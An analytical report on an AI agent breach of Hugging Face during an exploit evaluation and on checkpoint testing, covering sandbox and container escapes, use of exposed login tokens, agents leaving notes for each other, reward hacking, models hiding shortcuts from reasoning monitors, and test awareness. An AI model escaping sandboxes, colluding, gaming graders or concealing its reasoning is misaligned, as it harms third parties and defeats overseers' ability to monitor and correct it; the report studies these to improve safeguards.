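In its first explanation, on July 21, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said that they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The August 26 technical report also treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make a dishonestly obtained flag look legitimate.

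The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate. An agent looking for an old transcript might have been trying to copy the attack in it, or to see how the scorer had rated it.

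The order of events is better evidence. Agents had a working method for producing flags by July 9, two days before they broke into Hugging Face. If the flag had been their only goal, they would have had no reason to go on. A complete worked solution would still have been useful, because an agent could have presented it to the imagined judge as its own work. That may be why so many of the agents showed both interests.

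OpenAI's August summary is closer to the investigators' view than it first appears. It still calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but it also says that reasoning about the grader kept many agents working on Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. A reasonable reading is that agents first turned to Hugging Face to look for solutions, and that concern about the grader explains most of the effort that followed.

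Moving the answers somewhere safer would remove the first motive but not the second, which depended on a mismatch between what the agents had learned about the grading and what the grader did. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions also told agents that they would fail if they used any weakness other than the intended one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders cannot check its wording. An operator can avoid this mismatch by running the check described in the prompt. The agents needed a way out of the environment whatever their motive, so the case for closing it does not depend on knowing the motive.

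### How OpenAI changed the environment

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and cut all outbound traffic from the affected research environment. This time it did not restart within two days, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. The company examined each workload separately before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment.

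High-risk code now has to run inside virtual machines. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can give an agent access to the whole computer. This happened on July 19, when agents got out of a container and onto the computer running it. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that breaks out of a container inside it is still confined to the virtual machine.

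OpenAI also describes two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and another in the wider cluster. An agent that takes control of the first should not be able to switch off the second. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail in 1 of every 10,000 cases. But the failures are not independent if both layers allow the route that the agent takes. The July evaluation needed containers to reach Artifactory, and Artifactory to reach the public registries, so both layers would have had to allow those connections and would not have stopped the agents on their own.

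Removing shared services addresses the July route more directly. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain, and that technical controls now block direct and transitive internet access for high-risk workloads. The exception is a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for particular tasks. That service deserves the same suspicion as Artifactory, since agents had already misused an earlier web cache at OpenAI during training in May.

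The last change is continuous testing, in which OpenAI's own models attack the boundaries to see whether they hold. According to the technical report, establishing a security guarantee once is not enough because the systems behind it keep changing. A gap can open when somebody makes a mistake, when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, or when an engineer alters a system without knowing that security depends on it. For example, if each change had a 0.5% chance of opening a gap and engineers made 20 changes a week, the chance of at least one gap after ten weeks without a test would be 63%. With a weekly test that found every gap, the chance of a new one in any given week would still be 9.5%, but none would stay open for longer than a week.

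Such a test will find every gap only if the attacking model is at least as good at finding them as the model under evaluation, and has comparable time and a comparable number of copies running. OpenAI's August documents describe the automated testing as partly under development, with existing security teams doing the first assessments. The documents give no results for the new boundaries. OpenAI will also need to run these tests where a successful attack does no harm, because the testing could otherwise cause another incident.

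OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of how often the company's models attempt this kind of escape. The test uses a simulated environment that combines the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy infrastructure for the model to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra, OpenAI's next model, never did. This is a large improvement, but a secure boundary is still necessary. OpenAI does not give the number of tests. If there were 300, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 attempts to break out in an evaluation with 10,000 agents.

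## OpenAI's training runs and the thresholds it set afterwards

After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its training and testing records for the origin of the agents' behaviour. It reviewed millions of attempts, including the models' written reasoning. Some of the habits the agents showed in July had already appeared in the spring, during the reinforcement learning (RL) that produced the research model behind most of the attack.

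### Tasks with missing pieces

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files behind several Google Drive links. It had no internet access, so it could not open them. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept working and eventually tried to make Artifactory, the package store that many runs shared, fetch the files. The attempt failed, but it left a file in Artifactory.

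Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for an upload. On May 13, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. The experiment allowed some web access through a cache, and when ordinary searches failed, the agent turned to Hugging Face's website, guessing that the exercise might have come from there. It tried a user's login token that somebody had left exposed online. In July, agents also guessed that Hugging Face held useful material, and they too used exposed tokens. By May 26, agents had found a way to make Artifactory connect to the internet for them.

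Other tasks lacked a function rather than a file. One agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a mock social media site whose interface had no way to do this. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden original and comparing the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the original, then copied the original and submitted the copy. Both agents received a positive reward.

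OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it says that unstable infrastructure, small misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

### What rose during training and what stayed flat

In one run that contributed to the research model, out-of-bounds probing became more common over the part of training that OpenAI charted. Cheating in general also rose over the runs behind the incident. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which would be sensible in many real jobs, and OpenAI admits that it finds it hard to decide what counts as cheating.

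The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat over the run, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool, and believes they carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. Agents wrote notes into shared systems, sometimes only as a memory aid, and other agents that found the notes inferred that they were not alone.

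A developer who only counted messages would have missed that change. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 attempts contain an unauthorised message both early and late in a run, but the number in which agents pass each other answers or logins rises from 1 to 15. An alarm set at 60 messages would not go off, but a separate alarm set at 5 serious cases would. Someone has to decide beforehand which cases are serious.

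OpenAI gives no rates for any of these trends. By then the company also knew what to look for, which made such behaviour much easier to find than it would have been in May. The review relied partly on written reasoning, so a model that became more open about its probing would have seemed to probe more. As far as the published record shows, nobody outside OpenAI has checked the findings, and Wijk and colleagues left the training incidents out of their investigation.

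### How a broken task rewards probing

In a common form of RL, the model attempts the same task many times. Training then makes attempts that score above the task's average more likely, and those that score below it less likely. In the table's example, a model attempts a task 100 times and probes its surroundings in two of those attempts, one of which succeeds. The table compares a task that works with one that has a missing file, and adds up how far the two probing attempts score above or below the average.

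| | Working task | Broken task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts that succeed | 60 of 98 | 0 of 98 |
| Probing attempts that succeed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average score | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Total push on probing | −0.22 | +0.98 |

The model probes equally often and equally well in both tasks. Training slightly discourages probing when the task works, because ordinary effort scores better, but strongly favours it when the task is broken, because nothing else scores. In the broken task, this effect grows as the model probes more. If the model later probes in four attempts out of 100 and succeeds in two, it roughly doubles.

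Besides the particular trick, the model may learn a general habit of exploring machines when its tools fail, if doing so has often raised its score. This fits OpenAI's finding that probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing. It also fits the behaviour of the July agents, most of which turned to the message board after getting stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But OpenAI does not report repeating any part of the run without the broken tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown. Repairing tasks would not have been enough, because the agent found a way to copy the original in the library task even though that task had a legitimate solution.

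### What a checkpoint test in May could have shown

OpenAI could probably have found the habit by testing a checkpoint saved in mid-May, though an ordinary hacking evaluation with working tools and solvable tasks might well have missed it. The test needed tasks with something missing, a dummy shared service the agent could reach, and a record of everything the agent tried. OpenAI could have run it on an early checkpoint and a recent one to see whether training was making the model more inclined to probe.

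Detecting a difference between the early and later checkpoints would have taken many attempts. If the early checkpoint probed 1% of the time and the later one 2%, 1,000 attempts with each would produce about 10 and 20 cases, a gap that chance could still explain. With 5,000 attempts each, the counts would be about 50 and 100, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

OpenAI already had far more attempts than that in its training records, and its later charts come from those records. The company had software for reading models' reasoning but did not apply it to every run that used tools. Its two accounts of where it used the software are hard to reconcile. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on frontier RL runs. Eight days later, it wrote in the technical report that it had focused on internal coding work rather than research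 workloads.

A test in May could have helped OpenAI decide whether to keep rewarding these attempts and whether to give the model access to a service that other agents could write to. It could not have predicted that some 700 agents would attack another company together, because that required a shared channel and a very large evaluation.

### Three responses, and no published numbers

OpenAI now says it will test alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, throughout a model's life. This includes intermediate and experimental checkpoints used only for research, training or evaluation. It also includes teacher models, whose outputs help train other models and can pass on their behaviour. The tests cover unauthorised actions, harmful use of tools, deception, reward hacking and failures to respect limits. Separate audits look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has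 yet thought to test for.

During RL runs, OpenAI will use severity thresholds to decide whether to contain a problem immediately, mitigate it during the run, or mitigate it before the next run.

OpenAI does not specify what each response involves, but its actions in July suggest what containment might look like. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and had locked away the parameters. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Containment also requires knowing where every copy of a checkpoint is running. On July 29 OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had been getting little traffic and which the first sweep had missed.

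For a less severe problem, engineers could repair the broken tasks, penalise the behaviour, or go back to a checkpoint from before it became established. Waiting until the next run takes the least work, but it leaves the current model as it is and is risky if training reinforces the behaviour. If agents probe in 0.5% of attempts and the rate doubles every week, it reaches 4% in three weeks. A threshold should therefore account for the trend as well as the current rate.

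OpenAI has not said how often a behaviour must occur, or how serious it must be, to move from one response to the next. Nor has it said how often it will test checkpoints, how many attempts each test will include, or who can overrule a result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a run has crossed a threshold, or whether OpenAI moved the threshold after seeing the result, which is what a pre-set threshold should prevent. There is a decent argument for keeping the test tasks secret, because they could otherwise end up in training data, but it doesn't apply to the thresholds.

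OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its next major model, includes a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI used the scale to label simulated coding work, in which Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above across 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A similar scale could be used to set training thresholds, but OpenAI does not say whether it uses one that way.

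### Monitoring and its cost

OpenAI's most definite published rule covers live alerts. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff correctly traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and let it continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it if they could not rule out a violation in that time.

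OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity, so an agent could keep going for an hour before anyone is obliged to act. That would have been fast enough in July, when agents took most of 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to control over several clusters, but a faster model would leave less time to respond.

The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. The detectors pass suspicious cases to larger models, which examine the reasoning and the actions together. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (running the model, as opposed to adjusting its parameters), though the figure varies substantially between workloads. At 20%, a team that uses 1,000 chips to generate a model's attempts would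 need about 200 more to monitor them. If generating attempts takes up 60% of the compute in an RL run, monitoring adds 12% to the total.

For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitors all RL training and evaluations that involve tools. Since August 7, it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

OpenAI applied a capability threshold to Astra while the model was still in development. The company's Preparedness Framework rates a model's cybersecurity ability as "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened systems of critical importance without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for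 cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The first condition is easier to meet than it was in the 2023 version, which referred to all software.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger protection for the parameters. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

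Requiring safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical, rather than when the model "has reached" that level, reverses the burden of proof. If the tests so far leave a 20% chance that the model is Critical, a developer who acts only when 90% sure would do nothing, while one who acts unless the chance is below 5% would bring in the safeguards at once.

Poor testing also allows training to continue under the first rule, because evaluators who test a checkpoint badly will seldom be 90% sure of anything. Under the second rule, poor testing delays training, which gives the developer a reason to test better. This matters most in the middle of a run, when elicitation tends to be poor. Acting on doubt at that stage works much like a safety margin. With Astra, acting on doubt meant that stricter controls were in place 25 days before OpenAI announced that the model had reached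 the level.

The weaker trigger, that a developer "cannot rule out" a capability level, still needs a standard of evidence. No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a developer who applied the trigger literally would have to restrict every model. A loose reading would let the developer ignore it. OpenAI did not say what result would have allowed it to rule the level out.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

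On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The best evidence came from long tests on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. With up to 64 helper agents, Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

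Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, it could not exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore assembled a set of 20 newer flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and used two zero-days in the process.

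Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, found a large improvement but a less alarming level of capability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any in the top category. The system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

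Those findings fit poorly with a threshold that refers to "many" hardened systems, since OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system. The difference may come from the choice of targets, or from how much time and help the model had. OpenAI seems to have resolved the remaining doubt cautiously, which is right for a model in development, because underrating it could lead to weak isolation in the next test.

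### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It has not disclosed when the halt began, as Techzine's *OpenAI slows down AI development after ‘Hugging Face’ incident* noted, and its explanations differ slightly. On August 18 it cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. On September 1 it said the halt was a response to the breach, to give it time to strengthen its training infrastructure. The halt may therefore not be an example of a test result stopping a run. The restrictions of August 7 are a clearer example, because OpenAI tied them directly to the finding about Astra.

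A larger RL run stayed on hold until August 28, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not by itself delay the version that OpenAI released on September 3. OpenAI restarted the run four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical, so outsiders had no chance beforehand to question the restart in light of that designation. The restart did not violate the framework, which requires safeguards at the Critical level rather than a permanent stop.

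eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called OpenAI's pause "narrower than the word implies" because it covered only RL on certain models and the one large run, while smaller-scale work continued. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, argues that such pauses will mean very little if OpenAI can do most of a successor's training within a week.

That is a strong objection to the pause as a way of slowing AI progress, but a weaker one to a pause for repairs, which only has to last until the repairs are done. However, OpenAI has published no test results for the repaired environment, so nobody outside the company can judge whether two weeks, or five, was enough. With training runs that short, a developer that takes a month over a full assessment could also train several successors before finishing it, and would have to rely on quick tests and live monitoring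 during the run.

OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presents the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach.

### A test with decoys

A model with Critical ability could do serious damage without any malicious user, by going beyond its task as the July agents did. To test whether Astra would go beyond its task, OpenAI hid a second flag in some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The flag was in a decoy, a service near the target that was not part of the assignment. One decoy was a package registry with a flaw in how it renewed login tokens, much like the flaw that gave agents control of Artifactory in June. Breaking into a decoy took about as much work as solving one of the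 easier ExploitGym tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never attacked them. It solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of attempts and failed in the rest.

Sol's high rate makes Astra's rate of zero more informative, because it shows that an agent could find the decoys and that they were tempting. Lack of skill can't explain Astra's result, since Astra is the better hacker. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on decoy exercises to prepare it for this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If that is right, some of that training carried over to a new situation.

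OpenAI also tested for unauthorised communication. In a sample of Sol's attempts at the decoy tasks, 43% included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. In a separate exercise, agents with a browsing task but no internet access found a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of cases. Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of cases.

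These results cover a few specific temptations, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested another. In its simulation, Astra faced difficult hacking tasks, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 attempts (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. Even so, a developer would not have expected the 12% rate from the decoy results alone.

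*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same doubt about the decoy test, arguing that the set-up is contrived and that Astra may have behaved well because it recognised a test. By the post's reading of OpenAI's charts, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its attempts. But the same charts show Sol doing so in close to 100% of its attempts, and Sol attacked the decoys more than half the time, so recognising a test is evidently not enough to make a model behave well. OpenAI adds that most of Astra's reasoning of this kind was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, not about the decoys.

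Astra might still respond to a suspected test differently from Sol, or leave its suspicions out of its written reasoning. Apollo Research tested a near-final version for deception and sabotage. It found so much explicit awareness of being tested that it did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

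### The effect of the production harness

OpenAI also measured how often a model attacked surrounding infrastructure when it attempted ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt that customers get. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the task. OpenAI uses shorter, more generic prompts in its own evaluations of research models. The production prompt tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm, and attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it was used.

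OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness in one passage of the technical report and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It does not name the model or give the starting rate. If that rate were the 56% from the decoy test, a hundredfold fall would leave about one attack in every 180 attempts.

The experiment shows that changing the software and instructions around a model can strongly affect its behavior, even when its parameters stay the same. OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. If the instructions were mostly responsible, adding a few sentences about boundaries to the prompt would be an easy precaution in any hacking evaluation, but it would not replace a secure sandbox.

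The low rate is also weak evidence of how a checkpoint behaves in training, where it runs under the training harness, often on tasks that reward it for whatever succeeds. Developers therefore need to measure misbehaviour in the setting where the checkpoint will run next. A checkpoint that behaves well as a coding assistant may behave quite differently in a hacking evaluation with a shorter prompt and a task it cannot solve.

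## Whether a checkpoint's test results can be trusted

A model that plans to cheat often writes the plan down, so developers judge a checkpoint partly by reading its written reasoning. In October 2026, Google reported that this evidence had become less reliable in one training run because a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The model learned to mention its shortcuts less but kept taking them.

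### What Google measured

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that Google did not use for any production model. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

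The 61% refers to how often certain terms appeared, while the last two figures are shares of the hacks. The table applies these figures to a model that starts with 1,000 hacks in 10,000 attempts, assuming the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features.

| | Start of run | End of run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
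| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 | +310% |

On these assumptions, the number of openly discussed hacks fell by only a tenth, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The model may have kept describing many of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words.

Suppose a developer planned to pause training if hacking-related terms appeared more than 50 times per 10,000 attempts. An early checkpoint with a rate of 80 would fail, while a checkpoint at the end of the run with a rate of 31 would pass, even though it hacked more often and hid it more often. OpenAI's severity thresholds could produce the same error if they relied mainly on what models write.

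A criterion based on the solutions would have moved in the right direction, but it is harder to apply because someone has to recognise a shortcut without the model's own description of it. A spreadsheet with the right total looks the same whether the model calculated the figure or copied it from a hidden answer file. A developer can check the record of the model's actions to see whether it opened the file, but only after thinking of that shortcut and deciding what would count as evidence of it.

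### How a penalty teaches silence

Suppose a shortcut earns one point if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader detects it. A grader that can read the model's reasoning detects 90% of the shortcuts the model discusses there and 20% of those it does not. Shortcuts the model discusses then earn 0.1 points on average, and those it does not discuss earn 0.8. If the task is hard and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, they earn 0.3 on average. Training will then favour undiscussed shortcuts over honest work, and honest work over discussed shortcuts. On an easy task where honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, training will favour honest work over both. The penalty for detected shortcuts therefore does some good on easy tasks and the most harm on hard or broken ones, where a developer most needs to know what the model is doing.

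If the grader can't see the model's reasoning, it detects 20% of shortcuts whether or not the reasoning mentions them. The model still gains by cheating, but no longer gains by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Google's comparison fits this account. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is decent evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, though it comes from only two runs. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which can also happen in ordinary RL.

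Like Google, OpenAI accidentally graded models' reasoning, which it disclosed in May 2026. Developers can guard against this with a quick test before a run starts. They give the grader two attempts with identical actions and solutions, only one of which admits in its reasoning to taking a shortcut. If the scores differ, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to a statement the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He thinks developers who follow such rules have so far kept reasoning useful for monitoring, but that indirect pressure may be making it less useful. By his account, Argon can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

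A model may be able to control its written reasoning long before anyone measures that ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to have more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can make a result unreliable even when nobody has interfered with the model's reasoning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

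A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and the figure does not show that doing so changed the model's behaviour. But such a high rate makes it hard to find out whether it did, because only about 20 of 500 test runs would be free of the suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs could still be as high as 14%. Those 20 runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as having short tasks.

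Test awareness generally makes a pass less reliable, more so than a fail. A model that would misbehave in real use can pass by behaving well whenever it suspects a test, but a well-behaved model has no similar reason to fail. For example, suppose one checkpoint in five would attack an outside system in real use. Suppose also that the test exposes 90% of those checkpoints if they don't suspect a test but only 20% if they do, and that it wrongly fails 2% of the harmless checkpoints.

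| Chance that the checkpoint is dangerous | Model suspects nothing | Model suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a pass | 2% | 17% |
| After a fail | 92% | 71% |

When a model is suspicious, a pass barely changes the developer's estimate, but a fail still more than triples it. A developer who uses the test to decide whether to continue training should therefore act on a fail but seek other evidence before relying on a pass.

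Hacking evaluations are a partial exception, because a model that attacks a real server may have thought the server was part of the exercise. Even then, the failure shows that the model will attack a real system when it is mistaken about its environment. That is reason enough to fix the environment before running another test.

Awareness of being tested can also create a false trend between checkpoints. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and in none of the runs where it does. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs early in training and in 90% later on, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 1%. The developer would see an eightfold improvement, although the model had only become better at recognising tests. Reporting the rate of suspicion beside each result would help, provided that the model still wrote its suspicions down, which it might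 not do after an accident like Google's.

According to thezvi, Argon is much more aware of being tested than before, and the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. He quotes its reasoning about hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into software. Argon decides against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." A grader who looked only at the action would record good behaviour. But Argon's stated reason is that people would find out, which might not apply where the model expected nobody to look.

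A model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately do badly on a test of ability. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a model can't score well without the skill unless the task has a shortcut. Extra training on the kind of task being tested partly fixes this, because it rewards the model for doing its best.

### The tested version and the released one

OpenAI used such training to estimate the worst that others could do with gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. After the release, OpenAI could not withdraw the parameters or add filters to other people's copies, and users could train away the models' refusals. So OpenAI did that training itself before the release. It fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint of the larger model to bring out its worst-case abilities, using capture-the-flag tasks for hacking and web research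 tasks for biology. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in either area.

METR and other outside experts reviewed the method. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI added charts of how hacking and biology scores rose with more attempts, separated refusals from other kinds of failure, and added practice at troubleshooting laboratory procedures to the fine-tuning. For the hacking tests, it also tried keeping the best of several attempts by the model, but it declined to do this for every evaluation because it expected little further gain. Such a review can find a weakness in the method, but it can't confirm the scores as repeating the experiments would.

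A near-final checkpoint is a reasonable substitute for the released model in a test like this, because the heavy fine-tuning probably outweighs any small changes OpenAI made after that checkpoint. It is a poorer substitute in a test of default behaviour, which developers often change in the last stages of training. The fine-tuned copy reveals even less about default behaviour, since OpenAI had trained it to act differently.

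How well an earlier checkpoint predicts the final model's behaviour may depend on the developer. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. To the team's surprise, later stages such as RL seemed to matter less. If that holds, a Gemini checkpoint from just after supervised fine-tuning is a fairly good guide to the finished model. The researchers warn against extending the finding to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Two results support this warning. Out-of-bounds probing rose during RL at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, and silent hacking more than tripled as a share of all hacking in a small run at Google.

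Results can also become outdated even when a model's parameters stay the same, because customers receive the model together with its filters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. The institute could not properly test whether the final version worked. Its finding was sound, but it applied to a configuration that OpenAI had since replaced.

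A developer could reveal such gaps by publishing a digital fingerprint of the parameters that evaluators tested and the version of each filter, then doing the same at release. If the fingerprints differed, the developer could repeat a sample of the tests.

### Outside assessment of a training run

Fingerprints would not have revealed Google's problem, which arose in the grader. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine a model's training as well as the finished model. Apollo is mainly concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argues that a finished model can escape detection if it chooses well when to scheme and people cannot understand its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may be clumsier or more open, so evaluators might catch scheming that they would miss in the finished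 model.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. The Google case somewhat supports its argument, because the model mentioned 89% of its hacks at the start of the run and 64% at the end. But taking shortcuts is a much simpler behaviour than scheming, and a mistake that developers can avoid caused the drop.

With the least access, evaluators test checkpoints without seeing any training data. They can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or query the checkpoints themselves and follow up on odd results, which Apollo considers strictly more useful. In the Google case, either arrangement could have revealed the rise in silent hacks if the evaluators examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A sample of 100 hacks from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one would have been enough, because about 11 of the early hacks and 36 of the late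 ones would be silent, a difference too large to be due to chance. If the model hacked in a tenth of its attempts, collecting that sample would take about 1,000 attempts per checkpoint. The tests would not have explained the change, and evaluators who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have reported an improvement.

A deeper level of inspection gives access to the training data, including the fine-tuning examples, the RL environments, the graders, and the model's attempts with their scores. An inspector with this access could have found the cause by reading how the grader worked and seeing that it received the model's reasoning, or by comparing similar shortcuts and noticing that the ones the model admitted to scored lower. She might have found it on the first day of the run, before the model had learned anything from the penalty. Apollo also wants such inspections because a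 test shows only what a model does in the test. Training records show whether the developer was rewarding the behaviour, and they are less affected by a model behaving well for evaluators.

The third kind of access is to the developer's decisions. The developer keeps a log of what went wrong during training and how it responded, such as by repairing a grader, returning to an earlier checkpoint or adding new training examples, and shares the log with reviewers. For Google's run, a log could have shown when staff noticed the fault and what they did with the affected checkpoints. An outsider could also have used it to confirm that no production model came from the run. The public now has to rely on Google's statement for that.

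Apollo wants decisions reviewed mainly because a series of sensible repairs can add up to training against the model's reasoning. A developer who sees alarming reasoning might train the model on more pleasant examples and stop when the alarming passages disappear. This can remove the behaviour itself or only the model's description of it. If each repair had a 20% chance of merely hiding the problem, the chance that at least one of five had done so would be 67%. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable, so reviewers would at first collect evidence without a standard to judge it by.

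### Secrecy, cost and expertise

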